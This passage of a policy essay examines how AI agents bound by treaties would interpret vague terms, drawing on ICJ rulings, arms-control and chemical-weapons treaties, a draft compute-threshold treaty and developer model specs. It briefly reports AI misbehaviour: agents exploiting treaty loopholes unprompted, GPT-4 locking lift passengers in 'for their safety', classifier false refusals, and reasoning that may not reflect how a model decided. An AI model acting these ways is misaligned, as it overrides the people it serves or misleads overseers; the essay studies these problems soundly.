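- **Object and purpose.** Australia stressed conservation and wanted a narrow reading. Japan stressed the sustainable use of whales and the freedom to hunt them under customary law. The preamble supports both purposes, since it refers to conserving whale stocks and to the orderly development of the whaling industry.
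- **Subsequent practice.** Australia relied on resolutions of the Whaling Commission, including one from 1995 that recommended killing whales for research only in exceptional circumstances. Japan replied that such resolutions were recommendations, and that it had not supported some of them.
- **Ordinary meaning.** Following one of its expert witnesses, Australia listed four marks of scientific research: defined and achievable objectives, appropriate methods (with killing as a last resort), peer review, and no harm to whale stocks. Japan offered no definition of its own.

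The International Court of Justice held that the convention's purposes justified neither the narrow nor the broad reading the two sides wanted. It found that resolutions Japan had not supported could not show the parties' agreement, and that in those adopted by consensus the Commission only asked governments to consider non-lethal methods. But the judges also found that Japan had a duty to cooperate with the Commission and so should give its recommendations due regard. They rejected Australia's four criteria as one expert's view of well-conceived science and declined to define "scientific research" themselves.

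These steps did not decide the case. The judges then concentrated on the words "for purposes of" and asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. They looked at the decision to use lethal methods, the number of whales, how Japan had chosen that number, how many its ships had actually caught, the programme's time frame, its scientific output and its cooperation with other researchers. Near the end of the hearings, Japan had accepted that its decision had to be objectively reasonable.

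JARPA II did badly on this test. The judges accepted that killing whales was not unreasonable in itself, since researchers could not get some of the data any other way. But they found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer. The research plan did not properly explain the figure of 850 minke whales, and by Japan's own calculations the samples of fin whales and humpbacks were too small to be useful. Japan used a six-year period to calculate one sample and a twelve-year period for the others, and its own expert called the six-year period "arbitrary". Catches fell to 103 minke whales in the 2012–13 season, yet Japan never revised its targets or objectives. After the programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which together used data from nine whales.

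On 31 March 2014 the Court ruled, by twelve votes to four, that the permits fell outside Article VIII, and it ordered Japan to revoke them. It accepted that the programme involved activities that could broadly count as scientific research. But it found that the permits were not "for purposes of" research, because the evidence did not show that the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its goals.

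Judges Owada, Abraham, Bennouna and Yusuf dissented. According to the International Court of Justice summary, Owada thought that Article VIII left the design of research mainly to the government issuing the permits. He thought a court should check that the government had acted in good faith and followed the procedures, but should not attempt a scientific assessment it was unqualified to make. He also objected that the majority had taken its test of reasonableness from a World Trade Organization dispute about hormones in beef, where the judges had used it to limit their own review. Bennouna doubted that concerns about sample sizes could prove a breach. He thought the majority also had to show that the whaling was commercial, since the moratorium covers only commercial whaling.

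*Dissenting opinion of Judge Abraham* (2014) accepts much of the majority's reasoning, including its refusal to define scientific research, but argues that the words "for purposes of" required the judges to examine what Japan was actually trying to do. To conclude that a programme presented as science was not for science, they had to cast doubt on Japan's good faith, which international law presumes. Abraham therefore thought that Australia should have needed particularly solid evidence, and that the majority had instead treated Japan as though it had to prove its innocence.

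Much of this disagreement concerned matters on which the Vienna rules give little or no guidance. All sixteen judges had the same text and evidence, but they divided over how much Japan had to prove. The rules do not fix how closely a court should examine a government's judgement or which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and an agent that follows a treaty needs answers to both questions. An agent that presumes its own government acts in good faith will seldom refuse, while one that demands a full justification for every permit will refuse often.

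An agent would have had a harder task than the Court because it would have had to judge the programme before the whaling took place. If Japan had asked an agent in 2005 to plan the first JARPA II voyage, the agent could have noticed that the research plan did not explain the sample sizes, but not how far catches would fall below target or how few papers would follow. The Court had both facts as evidence.

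### A word that changed its meaning

A treaty can remain in force long after the circumstances its drafters knew have changed. The San Juan River belongs to Nicaragua but runs along the Costa Rican border for part of its course. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica a permanent right to navigate there "con objetos de comercio". By the time the dispute reached court, Costa Rican companies were taking tourists on the river, and Nicaragua denied that the treaty covered tourism.

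In the International Court of Justice's *Dispute regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the judges had to interpret two words. The first, "objetos", was ambiguous in the ordinary way, since it can mean either "purposes" or "objects". Nicaragua read the phrase containing it as "with articles of commerce", which would limit the right to carrying goods. Costa Rica read it as "for the purposes of commerce". The judges relied on the surrounding words and agreed with Costa Rica, mainly because Nicaragua's reading would have made the sentence meaningless.

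"Comercio" was harder to interpret, because nobody in 1858 had tourist boats in mind. The judges reasoned that parties who use a generic term know that its meaning is likely to change over time. If they also conclude the treaty for a very long or unlimited period, an interpreter should generally presume that they intended those changes to apply. "Comercio" was a generic term in a permanent treaty, so it had its present-day meaning, which includes carrying passengers for payment. All the judges agreed that the right covered tourists, but Leonid Skotnikov would have relied on subsequent practice instead, because Costa Rican operators had carried tourists for years without protest from Nicaragua.

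This helps with open texture because drafters can allow for changes they cannot predict. It can also mislead language models, whose training text is mostly recent. A model that gives the words of an old treaty their current meanings will be right about "comercio" but wrong about any term whose meaning the parties intended to fix. Before looking at usage, an agent must therefore determine whether the parties intended a term's meaning to be fixed or to change. Even that might not settle the case of the glider, since today's speakers may also disagree about whether it is a vessel.

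### A court that could not give an answer

In December 1994 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The Court replied in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion, which states the law without deciding a dispute between particular states.

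The governments that took part drew opposite conclusions from the same treaties. Several treaties ban the testing, spread or stationing of nuclear weapons in various places, and some governments saw these as signs of an emerging ban on all use. Others argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepts five states' possession of the weapons, and therefore their use in some circumstances. The International Court of Justice (1996) found that the treaties might foreshadow a general ban but did not amount to one. By eleven votes to three, it held that no treaty or customary rule comprehensively prohibited nuclear weapons as such.

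The judges then turned to humanitarian law, the body of rules that protects civilians and limits suffering in war. The Court had no difficulty deciding that these rules cover nuclear weapons, although most of the rules are older than the weapons and the question might look like a typical case of open texture. It held that the rules apply to weapons of the past, present and future, and none of the governments before it had argued that nuclear weapons were exempt because they were new.

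The Court had difficulty applying those rules. Some governments said that a small nuclear weapon used against warships on the high seas might kill few civilians. The Court replied that none of them had specified the circumstances that would justify such an attack, or shown that it would not escalate into a wider nuclear war. But the Court also lacked enough information to conclude that every use would be unlawful. It held that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to humanitarian law, but said it could not "conclude definitively" whether it would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote decided the matter.

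The seven judges who voted against this finding held different views. Three had also voted against the finding that there was no comprehensive ban, but Gilbert Guillaume believed that a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons as the last means of ensuring its survival. According to the International Court of Justice summary, Guillaume also argued that where the law is silent, states remain free to act as they think fit. Bedjaoui warned against treating the Court's inability to say more as recognition that the weapons might be lawful. An agent that followed Guillaume would go ahead whenever the law gave no answer. Bedjaoui's warning does not permit this, but it does not forbid it either.

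Vladlen Vereshchetin, who voted for the finding, defended it by arguing that judges giving advice must state the law as they find it and may not fill its gaps. Part of the uncertainty was factual, since the judges did not know what a limited nuclear attack would lead to. The opinion therefore shows that fourteen judges, with written and oral arguments from many governments, could not produce an answer, but it does not prove that the law had none.

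### Do the rules always yield a result?

A defender of treaty-following AI could object that the method does not run out, because an agent that followed every step would always reach a reading. If Article 31 leaves a meaning unclear, the interpreter can turn to Article 32. If two language versions conflict, the interpreter must, as the last step under Article 33, adopt the meaning that best reconciles them. International courts use these rules to decide difficult disputes, as the whaling case shows. The defender could add that the nuclear weapons opinion was unusual because there was no dispute to settle.

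An interpreter can reach a reading by following the Vienna rules, but the rules may not determine which one, so two careful interpreters can complete every step and still disagree. The rules list what an interpreter must consider, but not how much weight to give each item. When a treaty has two purposes, as the whaling convention does, they don't establish which matters more. "Best reconciles" and "manifestly absurd or unreasonable" are themselves general terms with penumbras, and Hart made the same point about rules of interpretation.

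Courts end such disagreements with tools from outside the method of interpretation. They assign the burden of proof, count votes and, in a tie, let the president decide. In the whaling judgment, the majority also chose a standard for reviewing Japan's decision. These tools work because the parties have accepted the court's authority, and the losing side must comply even if it still prefers its own reading. An AI agent can copy a court's reasoning, but it cannot bind the other state to its conclusion.

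The objection is right that the rules of interpretation narrow the choice of readings. Applying them in the whaling case, the court rejected Japan's claim that Article VIII stood alone and Australia's attempt to treat non-binding resolutions as agreed practice. In the Costa Rican case, the rules helped the judges agree unanimously on how a seemingly open word applied to tourists. An agent that applied the same method competently could reject many bad readings, including some that suited its own government. Researchers have begun to test language models on these methods.

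Another way to guarantee a result is to add a rule for cases that remain in doubt. Guillaume's principle that a state may do what no rule forbids is one such rule. It would let an agent proceed in every doubtful case, so a treaty would restrain agents only where its meaning was already clear. The 2022 proposal for rival AI firms has the opposite rule, that doubts count in favour of more constraint. Articles 31 to 33 contain neither rule, so two states that want their agents to share a default will have to negotiate it.

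## Rules and standards in treaty drafting

A default specifies what an agent should do when a treaty's meaning is in doubt. Negotiators can also try to reduce that doubt. For the disputed bay, they could admit only vessels "with peaceful purposes" or exclude every vessel longer than 20 metres. Lawyers call the length limit a rule and the test of peaceful purposes a standard.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is set. Lawmakers set the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a court sets the content of a standard afterwards, when it applies the standard to what somebody did. An AI agent instead has to interpret the standard before the act, when it decides whether to refuse. A court may never review the case, so the agent's interpretation may be the only content the standard ever gets.

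Kaplow distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is. A rule can be a single number or 400 pages of tariff codes, and a standard can be the word "reasonable" or a list of ten factors to weigh. People who complain that rules are crude are often comparing a simple rule with a complex standard.

### When a rule pays for itself

Rules usually cost more to write, because somebody has to work out the answers in advance. Standards usually cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for courts judging them later. Let *w* be the extra cost of writing the rule instead of the standard, *a* the saving each time somebody applies the rule instead of the standard, and *n* the number of times the question comes up. The rule is cheaper overall when

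*n* > *w* ÷ *a*

Suppose the two states would need 100 working days to agree on "peaceful purposes" and 600 to agree on a length limit, because their navies would dispute the exact figure. Measuring a ship takes half a day, and investigating its purposes takes three days. The length limit therefore takes 500 more days to negotiate (*w*) but saves 2.5 days per ship (*a*), so the time saved equals the extra negotiating time after 200 ships. If twenty ships a year ask to enter, that takes ten years.

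AI agents change these figures in opposite directions. If they make both kinds of check ten times cheaper, *a* falls to 0.25 and the rule needs 2,000 entries to break even, which favours the standard. But agents may also check the treaty before every step, so a question that used to come up twenty times a year might come up 2,000 times in a week. This second effect should be larger for a treaty on conduct in computer networks than for one on nuclear tests.

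Agents can also save their answers. Once one copy of an agent has decided that seabed mapping is peaceful, a government can give that answer to all its other copies. As saved answers accumulate, the standard gradually turns into a set of rules. The other state's agents will be building their own set in the same way, and the states will not have negotiated either one.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey a law when they can easily find out what it requires before acting. An agent that can interpret a standard in seconds removes much of this advantage of rules, though the other party might not accept its interpretation.

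### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

The cost comparison so far assumes that the rule gives good results. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalisation that people follow even where it fails to serve its purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. It is over-inclusive because it stops some careful fifteen-year-olds from driving, and under-inclusive because it lets some reckless adults drive. Similarly, a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog but doesn't exclude bears. If the staff decided every such case by the rule's purpose, they would be treating it as a rule of thumb.

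These misfits belong in the formula. Let *e* be the average loss they cause per application, minus the average loss from people's mistakes in applying the standard. The rule now pays when

*n* > *w* ÷ (*a* − *e*)

and if *e* is as large as *a*, it never pays. Suppose the length limit turns away a harmless ship in one case out of 50, at a loss worth 25 working days, and admits a harmful one in one case out of 100, at a loss worth 100 days. The misfits then cost 1.5 days per application. If misjudged purposes would have cost half a day, *e* is 1, and the rule needs about 333 applications to pay instead of 200.

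Those error rates will change if a rival reads the treaty and builds a fleet of 19-metre spy ships. If one application in 20 then admits a harmful ship, under-inclusion alone loses five days per application, *e* rises to 5, and the rule is not worth having however often the parties use it. *Treaty-Following AI* lists the exploitation of loopholes among the main obstacles to agreements on advanced AI, and notes that agents might exploit them even without orders. An agent told to find the cheapest lawful way to map the bay would look for ships that the rule fails to cover.

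Parties could let their agents correct such misfits. Schauer observes that an official who admits the guide dog seems to claim less authority than one who extends the ban to bears, though he warns that this depends on which misuse of official power seems worse. For an agent acting for one party to a treaty, the ranking often reverses, because inventing an exception frees its own government to the other party's disadvantage, while extending the prohibition mostly restrains its own government. Two wary states might therefore let their agents extend a ban but not make exceptions to it, and write any exceptions, such as rescue at sea, into the text.

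### The missile that flew 480 kilometres, or much further

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, relied heavily on rules. It required both sides to eliminate their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and it named the existing types, including the American Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20 (Reagan Library, 1987). Schauer suggests that open texture does not affect closed sets, and a list of missiles already in service is close to a closed set. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

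For missiles not on the list, the negotiators specified how to measure range. A ballistic missile's range was the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it. A cruise missile's range was the distance it could fly in its "standard design mode" until it ran out of fuel. Other states can observe test flights, but a new cruise missile might never have flown its full range. Its range under this rule depended on its fuel capacity and engine, which its owner knew far better than anyone else.

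The dispute that ended the treaty was over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The US State Department found Russia in breach in every compliance report from 2014 to 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia denied this, and in January 2019 its military gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres. Both governments understood what the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold meant, but they disagreed about whether the missile exceeded it.

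In November 2018 Daniel Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said he believed Russia had concealed the breach by flying the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The treaty allowed tests from fixed launchers on land if the missile was not meant for use on land, so each set of flights could look lawful on its own.

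The United States left the treaty in 2019, and new evidence about the missile's range appeared in 2025. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cites a military source who said that a 9M729 fired on 5 October 2025 flew more than 1,200 kilometres before hitting Ukraine. The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025) reports that analysts also reviewed pictures of debris marked "9M729". If the source is right, the missile can fly more than twice the treaty's lower limit, although Russian engineers could have changed the design after 2019.

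An AI agent asked to approve the missile's deployment in 2018 could easily have compared the range with the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold. But it would have taken the range from its own government's files, and if they gave 480 kilometres, it would have approved the deployment. A numerical threshold prevents misreadings of the treaty, but not false or disputed measurements.

### Chemical weapons and the test of purpose

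The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention uses a standard for its central definition. Article II treats toxic chemicals, and the precursors used to make them, as chemical weapons unless a party intends them for a permitted purpose and keeps only types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. A party may therefore keep chlorine to purify drinking water, but that chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if the party puts it in a bomb.

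This definition covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. The convention also has three schedules, which list particular chemicals for declaration and inspection, and these lists can omit newer chemicals. In 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, but the parties did not agree to add Novichok agents to the schedules until November 2019. Using the agent as a weapon was already unlawful, because the ban depends on a chemical's purpose and not on whether it is listed.

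This breadth leads to disagreement about which purposes are permitted. In October 2002, Russian forces ended a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an anaesthetic aerosol, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments disagreed for years about whether "law enforcement" covers such chemicals. In December 2021 the parties decided that using aerosols that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement, but they did so by a vote, with Russia against. As the whaling case showed, a decision is weak evidence of what a state agreed to if that state opposed it.

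A treaty-following agent would have to apply the standard in ordinary work, such as processing an order for thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas. The agent can't tell the buyer's purpose from the chemical itself, but it can ask whether the quantity suits an ink factory, where the drums are going and who is paying. It has more facts to check than an agent that compares a missile's range with a 500-kilometre threshold, so a government that wants to deceive it would have to falsify more records.

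### Computing thresholds

Drafters of an AI agreement have to make the same choice. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a sample treaty against superintelligence, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its main limits are on the number of arithmetic operations developers use to train a model. It deals separately with post-training, which is further training of an existing model, and it measures groups of chips against Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

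| Activity | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Nothing |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | A report to a new international agency before the run starts |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | A ban, unless the agency grants an exemption |
| Post-training with more than 10²³ operations | A ban |
| Running a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s | A declared facility that the agency monitors |

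At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach the reporting threshold and two years to reach the banned level. Anyone who wanted to break the ban quickly would therefore need a cluster large enough for the agency to monitor. The drafters call their numbers guesses that need further study.

They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they chose computing power as a proxy. They also argue that numerical caps prevent disputes about qualitative wording, and cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. That cap did prevent disputes about wording, but in the 1980s the US government said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded it, while seismologists argued over how to estimate a test's yield from its tremors.

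As a proxy, computing power is over-inclusive, since a harmless medical model might need a very large training run. The draft deals with this through exemptions. Under-inclusion is harder to address because it grows with time. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take an eighth of that in two years, and after about four and a half years developers could train its equal without having to report it. The draft bans research into more efficient training, which should slow this trend if the ban holds. The drafters also acknowledge that new prompting methods could make an old model much more capable without further training.

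One loophole in the definitions is that they do not settle whether several post-training runs on one model count together, so a developer might try ten runs of 9 × 10²² operations instead of one run that exceeds the limit. The agency would probably notice, because each run is large enough to require a report, and the agency can order a pause. Developers can also train with less precise arithmetic, but the drafters closed that gap by counting operations in two ways and using the higher total.

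To keep the thresholds current, the draft lets the agency's Director-General change them immediately when waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the agency's 15-member Executive Council approves it. If the Council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. Amendments to the treaty's main text, by contrast, need every party's acceptance.

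These provisions update an outdated rule much faster than ordinary treaty-making could. An agent following the treaty would have to look up the current threshold before each run, because the figure in the signed text might be out of date. Schauer treats rules chiefly as devices for allocating power. A fixed number leaves power with the states that negotiated it, but the draft's procedure shifts that power, so a state that agreed to a limit of 10²⁴ could be bound by a much lower one that it had voted against.

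Besides numerical limits, the draft forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, a standard that could cover dangerous work below the thresholds. It also treats unauthorised development that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This avoids the inquiry into the developer's purpose that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires, but it sometimes attributes to developers a purpose they did not have.

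### "Human control" as a treaty standard

Governments that cannot agree on numerical limits may still agree on a general phrase. Britain, France and the United States committed in 2022 to maintaining human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in November 2024. These were political statements, but a treaty could adopt the phrase "human control" and apply it to AI more widely.

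The core meaning of human control is clear enough. A computer that launched a nuclear missile without any human order would not be under human control. But the penumbra is very large. Suppose an AI system defends a military network and counterattacks within milliseconds. An officer approved its instructions that morning and can switch it off, but learns of each counterattack only afterwards. Two governments that signed the treaty in good faith could disagree about whether this is human control. One could say it is, because a person set the limits and can intervene, while the other could insist that a person approve each attack.

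Negotiators could replace the phrase with a rule that a named officer must study the target data for at least 60 seconds and then confirm each attack. The rule would be over-inclusive for missile defence, where 60 seconds may be too long, and under-inclusive for an officer who waits 60 seconds without reading anything.

Kaplow's comparison leads to different conclusions for different uses of the phrase "human control". Decisions to launch nuclear weapons are so rare that a detailed rule would never save enough effort in application to make up for the effort of drafting it, though the harm from a single mistake could still justify one. Military agents may take millions of smaller actions, and for these a rule could quickly save more effort than it took to draft, if the parties found one that fitted. Until then, an agent bound by the phrase would have to judge whether its own supervisors are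 supervising it closely enough. It can count how often they override it, but it can observe little about how carefully they think before they agree.

### Directives made by machine

In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett argued that technology will make the choice between rules and standards obsolete. Lawmakers would set a general objective, and a machine would turn it into a specific instruction for each situation, which they called a microdirective. A car, for example, would display the lawful speed for the current road, hour and weather, so the driver would not have to follow a fixed limit or work out what speed is reasonable. The driver would know exactly what the law required, as with a rule, and the requirement would fit the circumstances, as with a standard.

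A microdirective is a rule for the person who receives it, because its content is fixed before the act, even if only by a few seconds. But a state that signed the treaty ten years earlier agreed to an objective and a machine, and could not have known then what directive the machine would issue to a particular ship at 6.40 one morning. For that state, the treaty still contains a standard, which the machine applies.

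The proposal also assumes that lawmakers can state their objective. A city can tell a machine to reduce road deaths without slowing traffic too much, and then adjust the balance. The two states that share the bay want different things from the ban, so they have no single objective to give the machine. They would have to negotiate the balance between fish and security, which the wording "no vessels" had let them avoid.

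Machines also need examples to learn from. A system that predicts what counts as careless driving can be trained on thousands of court decisions, but most treaty terms have few or none. The parties could produce examples by jointly deciding imaginary cases. If two delegations each spent half a day on each of 2,000 cases, they would use 2,000 working days, more than three times as many as the length limit required in the earlier example. This could still be worthwhile for a treaty that agents apply constantly. The machine would then extend the agreed answers to new cases, and a case unlike any of these, such as the drifting glider, would get an answer that neither state had approved.

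### Much longer treaties

Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest far more detailed treaties, which would leave negotiators to decide how the rules apply to different cases. The suggestion is soundly based on Kaplow's distinction between when a law's content is decided and how detailed it is. Drafters have kept many rules simple because the people who apply them can remember only so much. An agent can check 10,000 pages before each action, so a rule could provide separately for fishing boats, ferries, survey ships and gliders, and fewer cases would fit the rule badly. *Treaty-Following AI* gives the example of export controls tailored closely enough to let technology through for peaceful uses.

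AI agents help less with agreeing on a detailed treaty than with reading one. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated intermittently for nine years before signing the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty in 1991. AI systems can draft clauses in minutes and may help diplomats find compromises. But each specific clause shows someone in the diplomats' home countries what they are about to lose, which vague wording would have hidden.

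Provisions in a long text can also conflict with each other. A treaty of 50 clauses has 1,225 pairs that might conflict, and one of 5,000 clauses has about 12.5 million. Software can check many of these pairs. Heydari and Leowald's design borrows its conflict errors from Catala, a programming language for statutes that has already exposed a fault in the software that calculates French family benefits.

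Some conflicts are harder for such a program to catch. The draft treaty on superintelligence requires a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council to exempt a single project from the training limit, but only a simple majority to change the limit itself. Supporters of a project who fell short of two-thirds could therefore try to raise the limit for everyone, if the agency's staff were willing to propose it. The two provisions do not contradict each other, and a program could carry out both without an error. A reader would see the problem only by asking what the two-thirds requirement is for. The draft is an illustration, and professional negotiators might well have noticed this problem, but a text a hundred times longer would contain many more.

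Detail can even create loopholes. Lawyers often infer that whatever a list leaves out is allowed, and Schauer points out that the strength of this inference affects how far officials may extend a rule. If a treaty names 4,000 protected undersea cables, a state that cuts an unlisted cable can argue that the parties chose not to protect it. Drafters usually guard against this with a closing phrase such as "and similar installations". That phrase is a standard, so the agent has to decide what counts as similar.

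## How a written rule becomes a refusal

An agent can weigh a phrase such as "and similar installations" only if its developer has connected the treaty's text to the agent's behaviour. The four main ways to do this are to train a model on examples, train it to reason over a written policy, give it the text to consult while it works, or add a separate program that blocks certain requests. The choice of method determines when the interpreting happens and how much of it the other party to the treaty could inspect.

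### Four routes from text to behaviour

The best-known way of turning written principles into training examples is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced in 2022. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. A model that follows almost any instruction answers a set of harmful requests. A copy of it criticises each answer against one principle, drawn at random from a written list, and the first model revises the answer. After several rounds, the developer trains a new model on the revisions. In a second phase, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits a randomly drawn principle. The developer uses these choices to reward the new model in further training.

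Most of the interpretation therefore happens before anyone uses the finished model, in a great many small judgments. Under a principle against harm, one critique might count damage to reputation while the next counts only physical injury. The developer can keep and read the critiques, but the finished model contains only their combined effect, spread over billions of numerical settings. An inspector from another state could test the model on sample cases but could not find the point in training where it learned that a hospital's billing firm is not critical infrastructure.

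Developers can also train a model to reason over a written policy. In deliberative alignment, a method that OpenAI researchers described in 2024, the model learns the policy's text and practises working out how it applies before answering. Interpretation happens partly during training, when another model grades the answers against the policy, and partly during use, in the model's written reasoning. The agent's operator can store that reasoning, and two states could agree to exchange it after an incident, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

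In the third route, the developer puts the rule into the model's context, the text it can consult while it works. This needs no special training. *Treaty-Following AI* reports that the longest contexts have grown about thirtyfold a year since mid-2023, so an agent could have a long treaty, and perhaps much of international law, to hand. The parties could also amend the text overnight. But the agent interprets the treaty afresh each time, sometimes with odd results. In a dialogue that He and colleagues describe, GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, operated a lift under Asimov's Three Laws. After a passenger mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple asked for the lobby, and the model locked them in the lift for their own safety. It later let them out, reasoning that holding them any longer would do more harm than good.

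Anyone can read a rule that the parties have published, but it is harder to check that every agent a state deploys still has that rule in its context. Maas and Olasunkanmi count this among the unsolved problems of verification.

The last route is a classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and stops those it scores as too risky. The developer interprets the rule when choosing the classifier's training examples and setting its threshold. Outsiders could measure its error rate on test cases, but it typically gives no reasons for a decision. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) reports many false refusals by the classifier that guards Claude 4 Opus against biological misuse, including a refusal of a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. A classifier might reliably stop commands aimed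 at a listed power station, but it would do worse with a term such as "peaceful purposes", because a single command reveals little about what an operation is for.

Developers often combine these methods, so one agent can contain several interpretations of the same rule. It might conclude that an operation is lawful, but a classifier might still block it.

### What developers fix and what they leave to judgment

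Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document describing how their models should behave, and both documents set some firm limits but leave much to the model's judgment. Anthropic's original constitution was a list of separate principles. In January 2026 the company replaced it with a long explanation of the values it wants Claude to have, and reserved absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints, for a few especially dangerous kinds of behaviour. Its reasons resemble the arguments about rules and standards in treaties. Fixed rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but a model can apply them badly in unanticipated situations. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks a model needs broad principles to exercise good judgment in new situations, and that the company uses the document to generate training data.

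Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, and warns that the model's behaviour might not always match that vision. The international lawyer Yuval Shany observes in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that many parts of the constitution are broad principles rather than clear-cut rules. Shany adds that its definitions, examples and ranking of priorities help readers interpret those principles; few treaties provide as much guidance.

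OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand human intentions and values in situations their instructions do not address. The new version has five core values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the fixed part: OpenAI sets boundaries, the businesses that build on its models direct them within those boundaries, and users direct them within the limits set by both. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news item based on Reuters reporting, OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

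In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the revised Spec a solid document but argues that many of its new examples teach little about difficult cases, because several considerations already settle the answers. In Hart's terms, these examples come from the core. A treaty's drafters could make the same mistake by attaching examples that both delegations found easy to accept.

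These documents complicate the plan for treaty-following agents in two ways. First, a government that builds an agent on a commercial model is a customer, and its instructions rank below the developer's. A treaty can restrain that government only if it ranks above the government's instructions, so someone other than the government must give it that rank and maintain it. Second, Anthropic says that its constitution covers its general-access models and that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. Agents for armed forces or intelligence services could easily fall into that group, so their developers' public documents may contain little about how they behave.

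### A legal check before each action

Maas and Olasunkanmi sketch a procedure that combines written reasoning with a treaty text the agent can consult. They offer it as a simple way to test the idea, without claiming it is the most robust design. As an invented example, suppose that a treaty forbids each party to disrupt the other's "critical infrastructure", and that the parties accept a 10 percent risk of breach. A government orders its agent to stop a criminal gang that runs its software on a rented server in the neighbouring state. The agent plans to knock the server offline for two hours tonight.

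1. The agent looks for treaty problems in its goal and its plan. Stopping the gang breaches nothing, but the firm that prints a hospital's bills turns out to use the same server.
2. It finds the provision that the plan might breach and sets out the plausible readings. On a narrow reading, critical infrastructure means services whose failure endangers people. A middle reading adds whatever those services need in order to run. A broad reading takes in every company in the health sector.
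3. Since the text does not settle the matter, the agent consults other rules of international law and any rulings by the treaty's arbitral body, and then ranks the readings. It finds a ruling that a power company's payroll contractor was not critical infrastructure, because the lights stayed on without it. The agent gives the narrow reading a probability of 70 percent, the middle one 20 and the broad one 10.
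4. It estimates the risk of breach and compares this with the accepted level. The plan is lawful on the narrow reading and a breach on the broad one. On the middle reading it is a breach only if the hospital cannot work without its billing system, which the agent thinks 25 percent likely. The total risk is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15.
5. Because 15 percent exceeds 10 percent, the agent refuses. It may suggest another way to reach the goal, such as asking the hosting company to close the gang's account.

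The result depends heavily on the third step. If the agent had given the broad reading 4 percent and the narrow one 76, the risk would have been 9 percent and the attack would have gone ahead, with the same server, hospital and treaty. Choosing the accepted level of risk is a separate problem, but even a well-chosen level gives little protection if two competent agents can disagree about whether the same plan exceeds it.

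A full check before every action would also take too much computing time. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could use a kind of legal intuition to decide when a check is worthwhile, much as people consult a lawyer only about doubtful matters. Agents could also look up the stored reasoning of others that had faced similar situations, or put common questions to a specialised legal agent. These shortcuts depend heavily on the first step. If the agent never notices that the billing firm shares the server, it will not weigh the readings, and its records will contain no sign of doubt.

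### How often readers of the same rule disagree

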